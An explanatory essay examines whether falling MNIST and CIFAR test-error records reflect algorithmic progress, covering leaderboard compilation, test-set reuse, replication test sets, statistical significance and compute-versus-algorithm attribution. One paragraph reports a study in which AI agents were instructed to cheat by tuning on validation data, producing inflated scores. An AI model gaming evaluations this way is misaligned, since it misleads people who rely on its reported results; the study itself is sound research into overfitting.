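# Error-rate records on MNIST and CIFAR as evidence of algorithmic progress

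## MNIST, CIFAR and the record curves drawn from them

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are public collections of small labelled images that researchers use to test image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while the two CIFAR sets contain colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things. Researchers have published error rates on MNIST since the 1990s and on the CIFAR sets since 2009, always on the same test images, so anyone can plot the best results against the date. People who study the pace of AI have read the falling curve as a sign of algorithmic progress, which means better performance from the same computing and data, or the same performance from less of either.

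Any claim about the future of AI based on that plot assumes that a lower error rate on these images means a better classifier, that the fall in error came from better algorithms rather than bigger computers or more data, and that the trend will continue in some regular way. The claim also depends on the recorded error rates, so it matters who collected them and what the collectors missed.

### The images and the score

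Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges created MNIST in the 1990s by remixing digit images from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its images are 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, according to *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007), and the set has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Alex Krizhevsky, then a student at the University of Toronto, released the CIFAR sets in 2009. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, according to *IEA* (2018), and 10,000 of them form the test set. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images and the same split but 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Random guessing gives an error rate of about 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 99% on CIFAR-100.

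A computer stores an MNIST digit as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and a CIFAR photograph as a list of 3,072, because each pixel has three colour values. Most of the classifiers that set records are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The formula turns the pixel values into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. To train the network, a researcher runs a small batch of training images through it, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the gap, and repeats the process with the next batch. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used batches of 120, so each of its 150 passes through the 60,000 training images made 500 of these corrections.

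To score a network, the researcher freezes its parameters, runs it on the 10,000 held-out test images and counts the wrong answers. Test error is that count divided by 10,000, and accuracy is 100% minus the test error, so one image changes either figure by 0.01 of a percentage point. An and colleagues note that older methods unrelated to deep networks reach 97% to 98% accuracy on MNIST without much trouble. Researchers have therefore been competing over the remaining 200 to 300 test images.

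The record curve for a dataset is the lowest test error that anyone had published by a given date. If result *i* has test error *E*ᵢ and publication date *t*ᵢ, then

R(t) = the minimum of *E*ᵢ over all results with *t*ᵢ ≤ t.

A record curve shows the lowest error rate reported so far, so it can fall or stay flat but never rise. Only papers that set a record change it. If one of those is missing, the curve sits too high or drops too late. An erroneously low error rate is worse, because it stays in the curve until a real result beats it.

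### The records so far

Eckersley and Nasser built the notebook *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* in 2017 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. It lists dated results for all three datasets. The table gives the record at the end of each year, with the notebook's CIFAR accuracies converted to error rates. It omits the years before 2011 that had no new record.

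| End of year | MNIST test error | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.56% | – | – |
| 2003 | 0.40% | – | – |
| 2006 | 0.39% | – | – |
| 2010 | 0.35% | – | – |
| 2011 | 0.35% | 20.0% | – |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 9.5% | 45.8% |
| 2013 | 0.21% | 9.3% | 36.9% |
| 2014 | 0.21% | 6.3% | 24.3% |
| 2015 | 0.21% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| 2016 | 0.21% | 3.5% | 22.7% |

The CIFAR-10 record fell by a factor of almost six in under four years, from July 2011 to February 2015, while the MNIST record took eleven years to fall by a factor of 2.7. The records also fell in uneven steps. In September 2014, a paper on spatially sparse networks cut the CIFAR-100 record by about ten percentage points, and over the next fifteen months the record fell by no more than another 0.02 of a point.

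The MNIST column also starts late. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* gives error rates of 1.7% for LeNet1, an early network from LeCun's group at AT&T, and 0.82% for its successor LeNet5. The error rate fell threefold from LeNet1's 1.7% to the 0.56% of 2002, a larger proportional drop than the table records for MNIST in all the years afterwards. The same paper puts human error on MNIST at about 0.2%, though nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

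Some records were set by groups of networks, so a curve restricted to single networks would look different. The 0.21% error rate of 2013 came from a vote among five networks, as *APAC* (2015) points out. *APAC* reports 0.23% for a single network, the best single-network result its authors knew of.

The obvious source for error rates since 2013 is *Image Classification on MNIST*, an archived leaderboard from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. It lists 0.18% in May 2018 and 0.13% in January 2020. No later entry is lower, and the newest, from October 2024, is 0.20%. Two results from 2020 that the leaderboard omits are lower still. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) reports an error rate of 0.1% in its title, achieved by combining several kinds of network, and An and colleagues reached 0.09%, or nine wrong digits, that August. The 0.09% is a best case, because they trained 90 networks,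 combined them in two rounds of voting, and chose the combination that scored best on the test images. Random combinations of the same design averaged 0.19%.

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy without extra training data (images from outside the benchmark's training set) was 98.5% in June 2020, a test error of 1.5%, according to *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020). Researchers have reduced the error to about 0.5% by first training their networks on large outside collections of photographs, so part of the gain comes from data rather than method. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) uses the two CIFAR sets as an example of benchmarks that saturate one after the other, with CIFAR-100 not yet saturated when the paper was written.

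### Who compiled the curves

Much of the raw material came from Rodrigo Benenson, a computer-vision researcher who kept a website called "Are we there yet?". His page *Classification datasets results* lists 50 results for MNIST, 49 for CIFAR-10 and 31 for CIFAR-100. Readers could report gaps or mistakes through a web form. Benenson wanted to show which method was currently best, so he ranked results by score and dated each one only by year. He referred readers to MNIST's own page for additional results. His earliest MNIST entries date from 2002, which is probably why EFF's earliest entries do too.

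Crowdsourced lists can contain odd entries. One MNIST entry on Benenson's page has an error of 14.53%, nearly ten times the next worst, and looks like a mistake. It would not affect a record curve, which tracks only the lowest error so far. An entry on the CIFAR-10 list would: an accuracy of 94% from 2011. Its source is an unpublished piece on classifying CIFAR-10 manually, and the title shows that a person labelled the images. Anyone who plotted the list without reading the titles would have shown a record that no machine beat until February 2015. EFF's tables omit both entries.

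Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) contains no MNIST or CIFAR data, though writers on AI progress often cite it as a source for trends on both. Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, as a guide to what might happen once AI systems could improve their own. She looked at logic solvers, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Her vision data come from the PASCAL VOC challenges, which were contests in recognising and locating objects in photographs, and from US government tests of face recognition (FERET and FRVT). Her scores also differ in kind from the error rates reported on MNIST and CIFAR. For faces, she plotted how often a system failed to match two pictures of the same person when it was set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a thousand.

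Grace argued that a competition planned in advance is better evidence than a retrospective collection, because people who pick a problem after the fact tend to pick one where progress was fast. By that standard, a list like Benenson's is weaker evidence, although MNIST and CIFAR at least had fixed test sets long before anyone plotted the results.

In February 2017, Sarah Constantin, who had already written a survey called *Performance Trends in AI*, turned crowdsourced lists of results for six image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR, into graphs of the negative logarithm of the error rate against the date. An error rate that halves at regular intervals appears as a straight line on such a graph.

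EFF followed in June 2017 with its AI Progress Measurement project. It complained that there was no good single place to look up the state of the art, and it wanted to know which types of AI called for legal, political and technical safety work. Eckersley and Nasser merged Benenson's tables with material from Grace, Constantin and several others, and searched the research literature for what those sources lacked. A script copied Benenson's image results, which the team then edited by hand.

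Volunteers could add to the notebook, and Eckersley and Nasser asked them for results at or near the best of their day. If a preprint had several versions, contributors were to use the date on which the result first appeared, but the team admitted that it had not checked this carefully for roughly the first hundred data points. The team also did not record the speed or efficiency of training, though it said it would "love to". This is the most serious gap for measuring algorithmic progress, because readers cannot tell from error rates alone whether an improvement came from a better method or from more computing power.

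The dates are not fully reliable either. All but one of the MNIST entries before 2012 are dated 1 July, evidently a placeholder where only the year was known. For later papers, EFF mostly used the conference date, while Papers with Code used the preprint date. The network behind the 0.23% record of 2012, for example, is listed under June by EFF and February by Papers with Code. A few months hardly matter on a twenty-year curve, but they do on the steep part of the CIFAR-10 curve. According to a notice on Eckersley and Nasser's archived page, the EFF project was active during 2017 and has had no updates since. Its newest MNIST entry is from January 2016.

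Papers with Code took over the job on a much larger scale. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started the site in July 2018 and sold it to Facebook, now Meta, in December 2019, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), an account by the rival site Codesota. The founders first used a program called *sota extractor* to import existing tables, including EFF's, and planned to automate the extraction of results from papers, but much of the updating stayed manual. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (2025) still described leaderboards of this type as often incomplete, or missing for certain tasks.

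The MNIST leaderboard has no dated entry before 2012, so a decade of EFF's data is missing. Many older scores are rounded to one decimal, which turns 0.35% into 0.4%. That is a difference of five of the 10,000 test images, and the leaders differ by fewer. The 0.21% result from 2013 is listed without a date or a link to its paper, so it is missing from the site's sequence of records, which jumps from 0.23% in 2012 to 0.18% in 2018. *MNIST-NET10* describes an earlier ensemble with 0.19% that the leaderboard lacks. Even the 0.13% at the top may have the wrong date. In August 2020, An and colleagues cited what seems to be an earlier version of the same paper, under another title, and put the best accuracy in the papers they cited at 99.84%, an error rate of 0.16%. If it is the same paper, the 0.13% came in a later revision and the site gave it the date of the first version, a mistake EFF had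 warned its volunteers about.

Ott and colleagues tried to estimate how many record-setting papers were missing from Papers with Code. They drew 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. One part of their description implies that 14 of these reported a new record that the site did not have, but elsewhere they treat the 14 as all the record-setting papers in the sample. On the second reading, the 7,595 papers should include about 291 that set records, of which the site had 95, or a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could easily be anywhere between 20% and 55%. Ott and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that the omitted work is mostly of low impact. This makes the omissions less worrying for averages over thousands of benchmarks, but on MNIST they include the two lowest errors.

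Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. In 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, announced that he was reviving the site because, he said, nobody had maintained it after Meta acquired it. He uses AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards, and at launch he was checking the results himself. He started with high-impact papers that he already knew held records, most of them recent. For the history of MNIST and CIFAR, researchers still have to use copies of the old site's data from the end of July 2025.

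## Whether a lower test error means a better classifier

A record on MNIST or CIFAR counts as progress only if the new classifier would also make fewer mistakes on fresh images of the same kind. Each dataset's 10,000 test images are a sample, and they represent other images fairly only if researchers do not use them to choose or tune their classifiers. Researchers have used the MNIST and CIFAR test images this way for decades, a practice known as test-set reuse.

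### How reuse could spoil the score

Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks on MNIST, and each would misclassify exactly 1% of new digits in the long run. On 10,000 test digits, each network makes about 100 mistakes, give or take 10, depending on which digits are in the test set. If these chance differences are independent across networks, the lowest count is about 75 mistakes, and the researcher reports an error of 0.75%, even though that network is no better than the other 99. A second researcher then tries 100 variations of that network's design on the same test digits and again reports the lowest error. The published error could fall this way for years while the error on new digits stayed at 1%.

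*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes between testing many finished models in one go and looking at each score before designing the next model. Testing in one go does little harm, because the luckiest score improves very slowly with the number of models. Looking at each score can do much more harm. For example, someone could submit random guesses, keep the ones that happened to score above average, and combine them by majority vote. The result would do well on those test images but no better than chance on any others. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that, for problems with two classes, the worst-case gap between the test score and the true score grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of models scored and n is the number of test images. The worst-case gap is smaller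 with more classes, but this doesn't help much for CIFAR-10. Papers with Code counted more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, so k is larger than n and the theory doesn't rule out even a very large gap. Only testing on new images can show whether a lower test error means a better classifier.

### Fresh photographs for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Plenty of suitable pictures were left over, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set from the same source for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class. The most common keyword for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber", so a set full of airliners would have been a different test. One of the team picked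 about 9,000 candidates under the original labelling instructions, and another threw out the unclear ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of anything in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished.

All 30 models they tested did worse on the new images. Standard networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 85%, and the best fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. The ranking barely changed: one model moved four places and the rest moved three or fewer. A straight line fits the results well:

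new accuracy = 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.5.

For a version of VGG, a widely used network design from 2014, the old accuracy was 93.0%. Multiplying by 1.62 and subtracting 65.5 gives 85.2%. The measured figure was 84.9%.

Chance cannot explain a drop of eight points, since the margin of error on 2,000 images is about 1.2 points. That leaves reuse of the test set or distribution shift, meaning that the new images differ in kind from the old ones, even if only slightly. Recht and colleagues blamed distribution shift. Newer networks followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so reuse should have hurt them most, yet they lost fewer points than older networks.

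However, the newer networks often did worse in relative terms. The table shows five of the 30, with the error the fitted line predicts for each.

| Network (year of design) | Old error | New error | Rise in points | New ÷ old | New error from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 18.0% | 31.1% | 13.1 | 1.7 | 32.7% |
| VGG, 15 layers (2014) | 7.0% | 15.1% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 14.9% |
| Wide ResNet (2016) | 4.1% | 10.3% | 6.2 | 2.5 | 10.2% |
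| Shake-Shake, small (2017) | 3.4% | 10.2% | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout (2017) | 2.9% | 7.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 8.2% |

Both patterns follow from the same line. Rewritten for errors instead of accuracies, it becomes

new error = 3.5 + 1.62 × old error.

The rise in points is therefore 3.5 + 0.62 × old error, and the ratio of new to old error is 1.62 + 3.5 ÷ old error. As networks improve, the rise shrinks but the ratio grows, from 1.8 at an old error of 18% to 2.8 at 3%. Both trends follow from the same line, so the growing ratio is not separate evidence that newer networks had overfitted.

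But the argument from percentage points is not decisive either, because it depends on how changing the images should affect errors. If slightly harder images multiplied every network's error by AlexNet's 1.7, the best network would have gone from 2.9% to about 5%, and reuse might account for the other two points. The line would also fit if reuse had lowered every network's error on the original test set by the same number of points, a possibility Recht and colleagues concede in their follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

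Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, held out one part at a time, and retrained three networks on the rest plus the official test images. Researchers had not chosen models by their scores on the held-out parts, so if years of tuning had inflated the official score by two points, accuracy should have dropped by about that much. The best network scored 97.2% to 97.4% on the five parts, against 97.1% on the official test set, and the other two also did about as well as before. Three networks are a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large effect from reusing the test set.

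The shift is hard to see. In the 2019 paper, networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Nine graduate students labelled the images from both sets that were hardest for networks, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from small differences in how people selected the images. They tested this on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by making three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed in how many paid workers had agreed that a picture matched its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one set and rose by 2.1 on another.

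For CIFAR-10, the follow-up put the slope of the line at 1.69 and added a stronger network, whose accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The new line predicts an error of 6.4% for this network, but its actual error was 4.5%. The constant term is therefore not a lower limit on the error, and the line probably bends at high accuracy.

The record curve therefore correctly shows that classifiers improved, but it misstates the size of the improvement. From AlexNet to the best network in the 2018 study, the error fell by a factor of 6.2 on the old images but only 4.4 on the new ones. In percentage points, the gain was larger on the new images, at 24 points against 15. The size of a small improvement can also be misleading. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, improved one Shake-Shake network by only 0.12 points on the old test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one.

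### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner test, because its creators originally prepared 60,000 test digits and released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the creators had cropped, shrunk and centred the digits, and rebuilt the whole set from the original government scans. To check the copy, they trained a version of LeNet5 on MNIST and ran it on both versions of the released digits. Its error rate was 0.82% on the official images and 0.81% on the rebuilt ones.

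On the 50,000 recovered digits the error was 1.08%. Every other method tested also did somewhat worse there. VGG-11, a small modern network, had an error of 0.37% on the official test set and 0.53% on the recovered digits, and the best model, a combination of three networks, went from 0.24% to 0.32%. The methods ranked almost the same on both sets, but VGG-11 beat ResNet-18, another modern network, by four images on the official test set and lost to it narrowly on the recovered digits.

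Yadav and Bottou concluded that reusing a test set does make error rates on it misleadingly low, but by far less than people feared. Their figures may overstate even this effect. One of their methods, k-nearest neighbours, labels a digit by a vote among the most similar training digits. It has hardly anything to tune except the number of voters, so reuse should barely affect it, yet its error rose from 2.95% to 3.19%, almost as many points as LeNet5's. The 10,000 released digits were probably slightly easier than the rest for every method, since nearly half of them came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau whose handwriting was very clean.

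The order of classifiers holds up better than their error rates partly because all of them face the same images. If two classifiers both misread a digit, it says nothing about which is better, so only the digits on which they differ matter. Let *a* be the number of images that only the old classifier gets wrong, and *b* the number that only the new one gets wrong. The new classifier is better, with 95% confidence, if

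a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b).

In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. The first alone misclassifies 40 examples (*a*), and the second alone misclassifies 10 (*b*). The difference of 30 is well above the 12 required for significance, and it would remain convincing even as one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set. The error r​ate of each classifier is much less certain. After only 50 experiments, the margin on the first classifier's 2% is half a percentage point either way.

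### Why heavy reuse did so little harm

Evidence from outside image recognition also suggests that reusing a test set causes little overfitting. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout, and the private part decides the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of entries. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two percentage points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one. The five contests with larger gaps had very small test sets or splits that were not properly random. The top tenth of entries showed some signs of overfitting, usually worth less than a percentage point.

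One percentage point is small compared with the fall of the CIFAR-10 record from 20% to 3.5%, but it would be very large on MNIST, where the records since 2012 have all been within a quarter of a point of each other. The Kaggle result therefore supports the early records much more than the late ones.

One reason for the mild effect is that researchers' models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy would imply. Luck therefore inflates the best score among a hundred similar networks less than it would if their errors were independent.

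Another reason, according to Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, is that good recipes are short. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus improve models on eight tasks, including CIFAR-10, for up to several hundred rounds, and scored the models on the same validation images after each round. The models improved about as much on a separate set whose scores the agents never saw. A second agent then compressed each improved recipe into 32 tokens, or word fragments, and a fresh agent tried to rebuild the model from that note and the training data. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5%, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A note that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of individual images.

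They also made the agents cheat by giving them direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. Of the 102 models the agents produced, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. Fresh agents working from short notes could not reproduce any of those 38 scores.

The experiment carries more weight than the mathematics behind it. For a note of B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and n validation images, the gap between the rebuilt model's validation error and its true error is, with 95% confidence, at most

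√(((B + 1) ln V + ln 40) ÷ 2n).

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and the 5,000 validation images used for CIFAR-10, the bound is about 20 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for judging records. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose. The sizes they give for the CIFAR-10 test suggest that the validation and held-out images were the two halves of the official test set. The agents presumably knew methods from the literature that people had tuned on all of those images. Any advantage from that tuning would show up equally in both halves, so comparing them would not reveal it.

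But automated tuning can do harm. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found that about 40% of searches for the best training settings ended on settings that did worse on fresh data than ones the search had already found.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracies do not. For instance, the CIFAR-10 ranking largely agrees with the ImageNet one. The order of the records on a benchmark is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the error rates are specific to that benchmark's images.

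### How small an improvement the test sets can detect

A test set of 10,000 images is too small to distinguish classifiers with nearly equal error rates, even if it has never been reused. The MNIST records of 0.23% and 0.21% correspond to 23 and 21 errors. The standard error on 21 is about 4.6 images, so a difference of two could easily be due to chance. Yadav and Bottou's paired test is more sensitive, but it requires data on which errors the two classifiers share, which the record lists do not include. We can still calculate how many errors they would have to share for the improvement to pass the test.

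| Step in the record | Gap in images | Shared errors needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.56% to 0.40% | 16 | 4 of 40 |
| MNIST, 0.40% to 0.39% | 1 | cannot pass |
| MNIST, 0.39% to 0.35% | 4 | all 35 |
| MNIST, 0.35% to 0.23% | 12 | 5 of 23 |
| MNIST, 0.23% to 0.21% | 2 | cannot pass |
| MNIST, 0.21% to 0.18% | 3 | all 18 |
| MNIST, 0.18% to 0.13% | 5 | 12 of 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 20.0% to 9.5% | 1,050 | none |
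| CIFAR-10, 9.5% to 9.3% | about 20 | about 870 of 930 |
| CIFAR-10, 9.3% to 6.3% | 300 | none |
| CIFAR-10, 6.3% to 3.5% | 280 | none |

Good classifiers tend to misclassify the same odd digits, so two of them are very likely to share four or five errors, and the MNIST steps of 2003 and 2012 are probably real. They are not very likely to share every error, or all but one, as the later steps would require. The test also overstates significance when the numbers are this small. If the new classifier fixes four errors and adds none, a coin-toss calculation gives a one-in-sixteen chance of that happening by luck, which falls short of 95% confidence. Taken one at a time, the MNIST steps after 2012 therefore do not show that the new record holder was better than the old one.

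The lowest MNIST scores have a different problem, which is selection on the test images. An and colleagues reached nine errors, against 21 in 2013, and that difference would pass the significance test however many errors the two results share. But their random combinations averaged 19 errors, so ten of the twelve images gained since 2013 come from selection, as test-set reuse predicts.

Training also adds noise. A network starts from random parameters and sees its training images in random order, so the same program produces a slightly different classifier each time. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) reports a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points between runs on CIFAR-10. Jordan calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes 133 runs on average. The luckiest of ten runs would beat the average by about 0.2 points. The CIFAR-10 record fell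 by that much in all of 2013, so that improvement may be entirely luck. The falls of about three points in 2014 and again in 2015 are far too large to be luck, and so is the ten-point drop on CIFAR-100 in September 2014. The next improvement on CIFAR-100, of at most 0.02 points, is too small to mean anything.

Wrong labels matter most when error rates are very low. If a 4 is mislabelled as a 9, a classifier that reads the digit correctly is marked wrong, while one that repeats the labeller's mistake is marked right. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models get all but a few pathological MNIST digits right. With so few errors left, a handful of doubtful labels could decide which model holds the record, but they matter much less when classifiers differ by hundreds of errors. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science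 of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group says that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect just one label per image, even though some labels will be wrong.

CIFAR-10 also has test images that nearly duplicate training images. Recht and colleagues found about 800 of them, or 8% of the test set, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of them right. If a network gets all of them right, its error rate on the other 92% of images is the published rate divided by 0.92, so a published 7.0% becomes 7.6%, and 3.5% becomes 3.8%. The duplicates make every record about 8% lower than it should be, but they don't change the order of the records or the proportion by which the error fell.

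## How much of the fall in error came from better algorithms

Better algorithms are only one possible reason that classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR improved. A researcher can also lower the error by training a larger network for longer, or by collecting more images.

### Separating methods from resources

A network's test error E depends on the algorithm A, the compute C and the training data D:

E = f(A, C, D).

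The algorithm is the whole method, including the network's design, the rule for updating its parameters, and tricks such as mirroring the training images. Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training, each a single addition or multiplication. Data means the images that people collected.

Algorithmic progress is then an improvement in A alone. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measure it in terms of resources saved. If an old method needs C_old(e) FLOPs to reach error e on some training set, and a new one needs C_new(e), then

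progress factor = C_old(e) ÷ C_new(e).

Faster chips don't count as algorithmic progress, since they speed up each operation without reducing the number of operations needed. They do let researchers use a larger C.

A record curve gives only E and a date, and between any two records A, C and D may all have changed.

### A record from a bigger computation

The MNIST record of 0.35% from 2010 owed more to compute than to new ideas. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used a plain type of network that dates from the 1980s or earlier, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The previous records, 0.40% and 0.39%, came from more specialised designs. Cireşan and colleagues also distorted the training digits afresh before each pass, so training rarely repeated an image, but the 0.40% record of 2003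 had already relied on distorted digits.

The main difference was a graphics card (GPU), which ran the training calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network trained for almost five days and would have needed about six months without the card.

They trained five networks with the same method:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
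| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

Going from two hidden layers to five took about five times as much training and cut the errors from 49 to 35. That difference would pass Yadav and Bottou's significance test if the two networks shared at least nine errors, which is likely. The five-layer network also made four fewer errors than the 0.39% record, but that difference probably would not pass. The results therefore show that enough compute let an old, plain design catch up with its specialised rivals, but not that it was better than them. Compute alone didn't determine the error rate, since the nine-layer network trained for nearly as long as the best one and did clearly worse.

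Extra data also contributed to the records. The networks with the lowest CIFAR-10 errors trained on photographs from outside the dataset. This training also took more compute, so their one-percentage-point gain over networks trained without those photographs can't be attributed to data alone.

### Changing one thing at a time

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. The original digits, which came from postal codes, have probably been lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels. He used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The rebuilt network misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper. Neither rate is comparable with the MNIST records, which were set on different data.

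Karpathy then kept the size of the network and brought the methods up to date. The changes included a different formula for scoring the network's mistakes during training, a newer rule for updating the parameters, random shifts of the training images by one pixel, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Together they removed 61% of the errors. Karpathy also tried a training set about seven times larger, with and without the modern methods:

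| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The share of the improvement attributed to better methods depends on whether methods or data are counted first. Modern methods cut the error by 2.50 percentage points on the small training set but only 1.49 on the large one. More data cut it by 1.35 points with the old methods and 0.34 with the new. One solution is to average over the two orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. This attributes 2.0 of the 2.8 points, or about 70%, to the methods and the rest to the data.

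Karpathy's improvement from modern methods required extra compute. The modern version made 80 passes through the training images instead of 23, and training took almost four times as long. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) is therefore wrong to describe the improvement as needing no additional compute. Karpathy had checked that extra passes alone hardly helped the 1989 version, so the new methods deserve most of the credit, but they needed the extra compute to work.

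Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide progress on ImageNet between algorithms, compute and data. They fitted a formula for accuracy to published results and found that algorithms usually accounted for between 25% and 70% of the improvement from one well-known model to another. AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 trained on the same images, and the improvement between them was 71% from algorithms and 29% from compute. BiT-L trained on far more images, and its improvement over ResNeXt-101 was 25% from algorithms, 50% from compute and 25% from data. If CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, algorithms contributed a smaller share of the improvement in the recent records that use outside images than in the earlier ones.

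### Better results from less compute

The strongest evidence for algorithmic progress on CIFAR-10 is a comparison by Jordan. A leading method from 2011 had an error of 19.5%, half a point better than the record EFF lists for that year. Jordan's fastest program has an error of 6% and uses 26 times fewer FLOPs, so more compute can't explain the improvement. Both train on CIFAR-10's own images.

Jordan's other programs make it possible to estimate how much 26 times more compute would have been worth:

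| Test error | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4% | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The three points lie almost on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the error falls as a power of compute, E = k × C⁻ᵇ. The first and last rows give the exponent:

b = ln(6 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(7.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3.6 × 10¹⁴) = 0.405 ÷ 3.00 = 0.135.

Multiplying compute by 26 divides the error by 26^0.135, or about 1.55, so Jordan's approach should reach an error of about 3.9% with the compute of the 2011 method. The 2011 method had an error of 19.5%, so at equal compute, better algorithms cut the error by a factor of about five, much more than the factor of 1.55 from 26 times more compute.

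The exponent is probably a little too high. To get from 5% to 4%, Jordan enlarged the network, trained it for longer, and added Cutout and a new kind of connection between layers, so part of that gain came from changes in method. But even if extra compute did nothing to reduce error, the errors would still differ by a factor of 3.25.

The compute saved by the new algorithms is much harder to estimate. If the 2011 method improved with compute at the same rate as Jordan's, it would need about 6,200 times more compute to cut its error from 19.5% to 6%. Multiplying that by the 26 gives a progress factor of about 160,000. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.135, the old method would need only about 360 times more compute. Nobody has trained the 2011 network at anything like that scale, and its error might stop falling well above 6%.

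### Fixing the accuracy and measuring the cost

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by choosing an accuracy that the old method reached and measuring how much compute later methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this on ImageNet. They retrained later designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. They calculated the compute for each design by multiplying the FLOPs per image, the number of images in each pass through the training data, and the number of passes. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much calculation in each. Compute requirements therefore halved about every 16 months.

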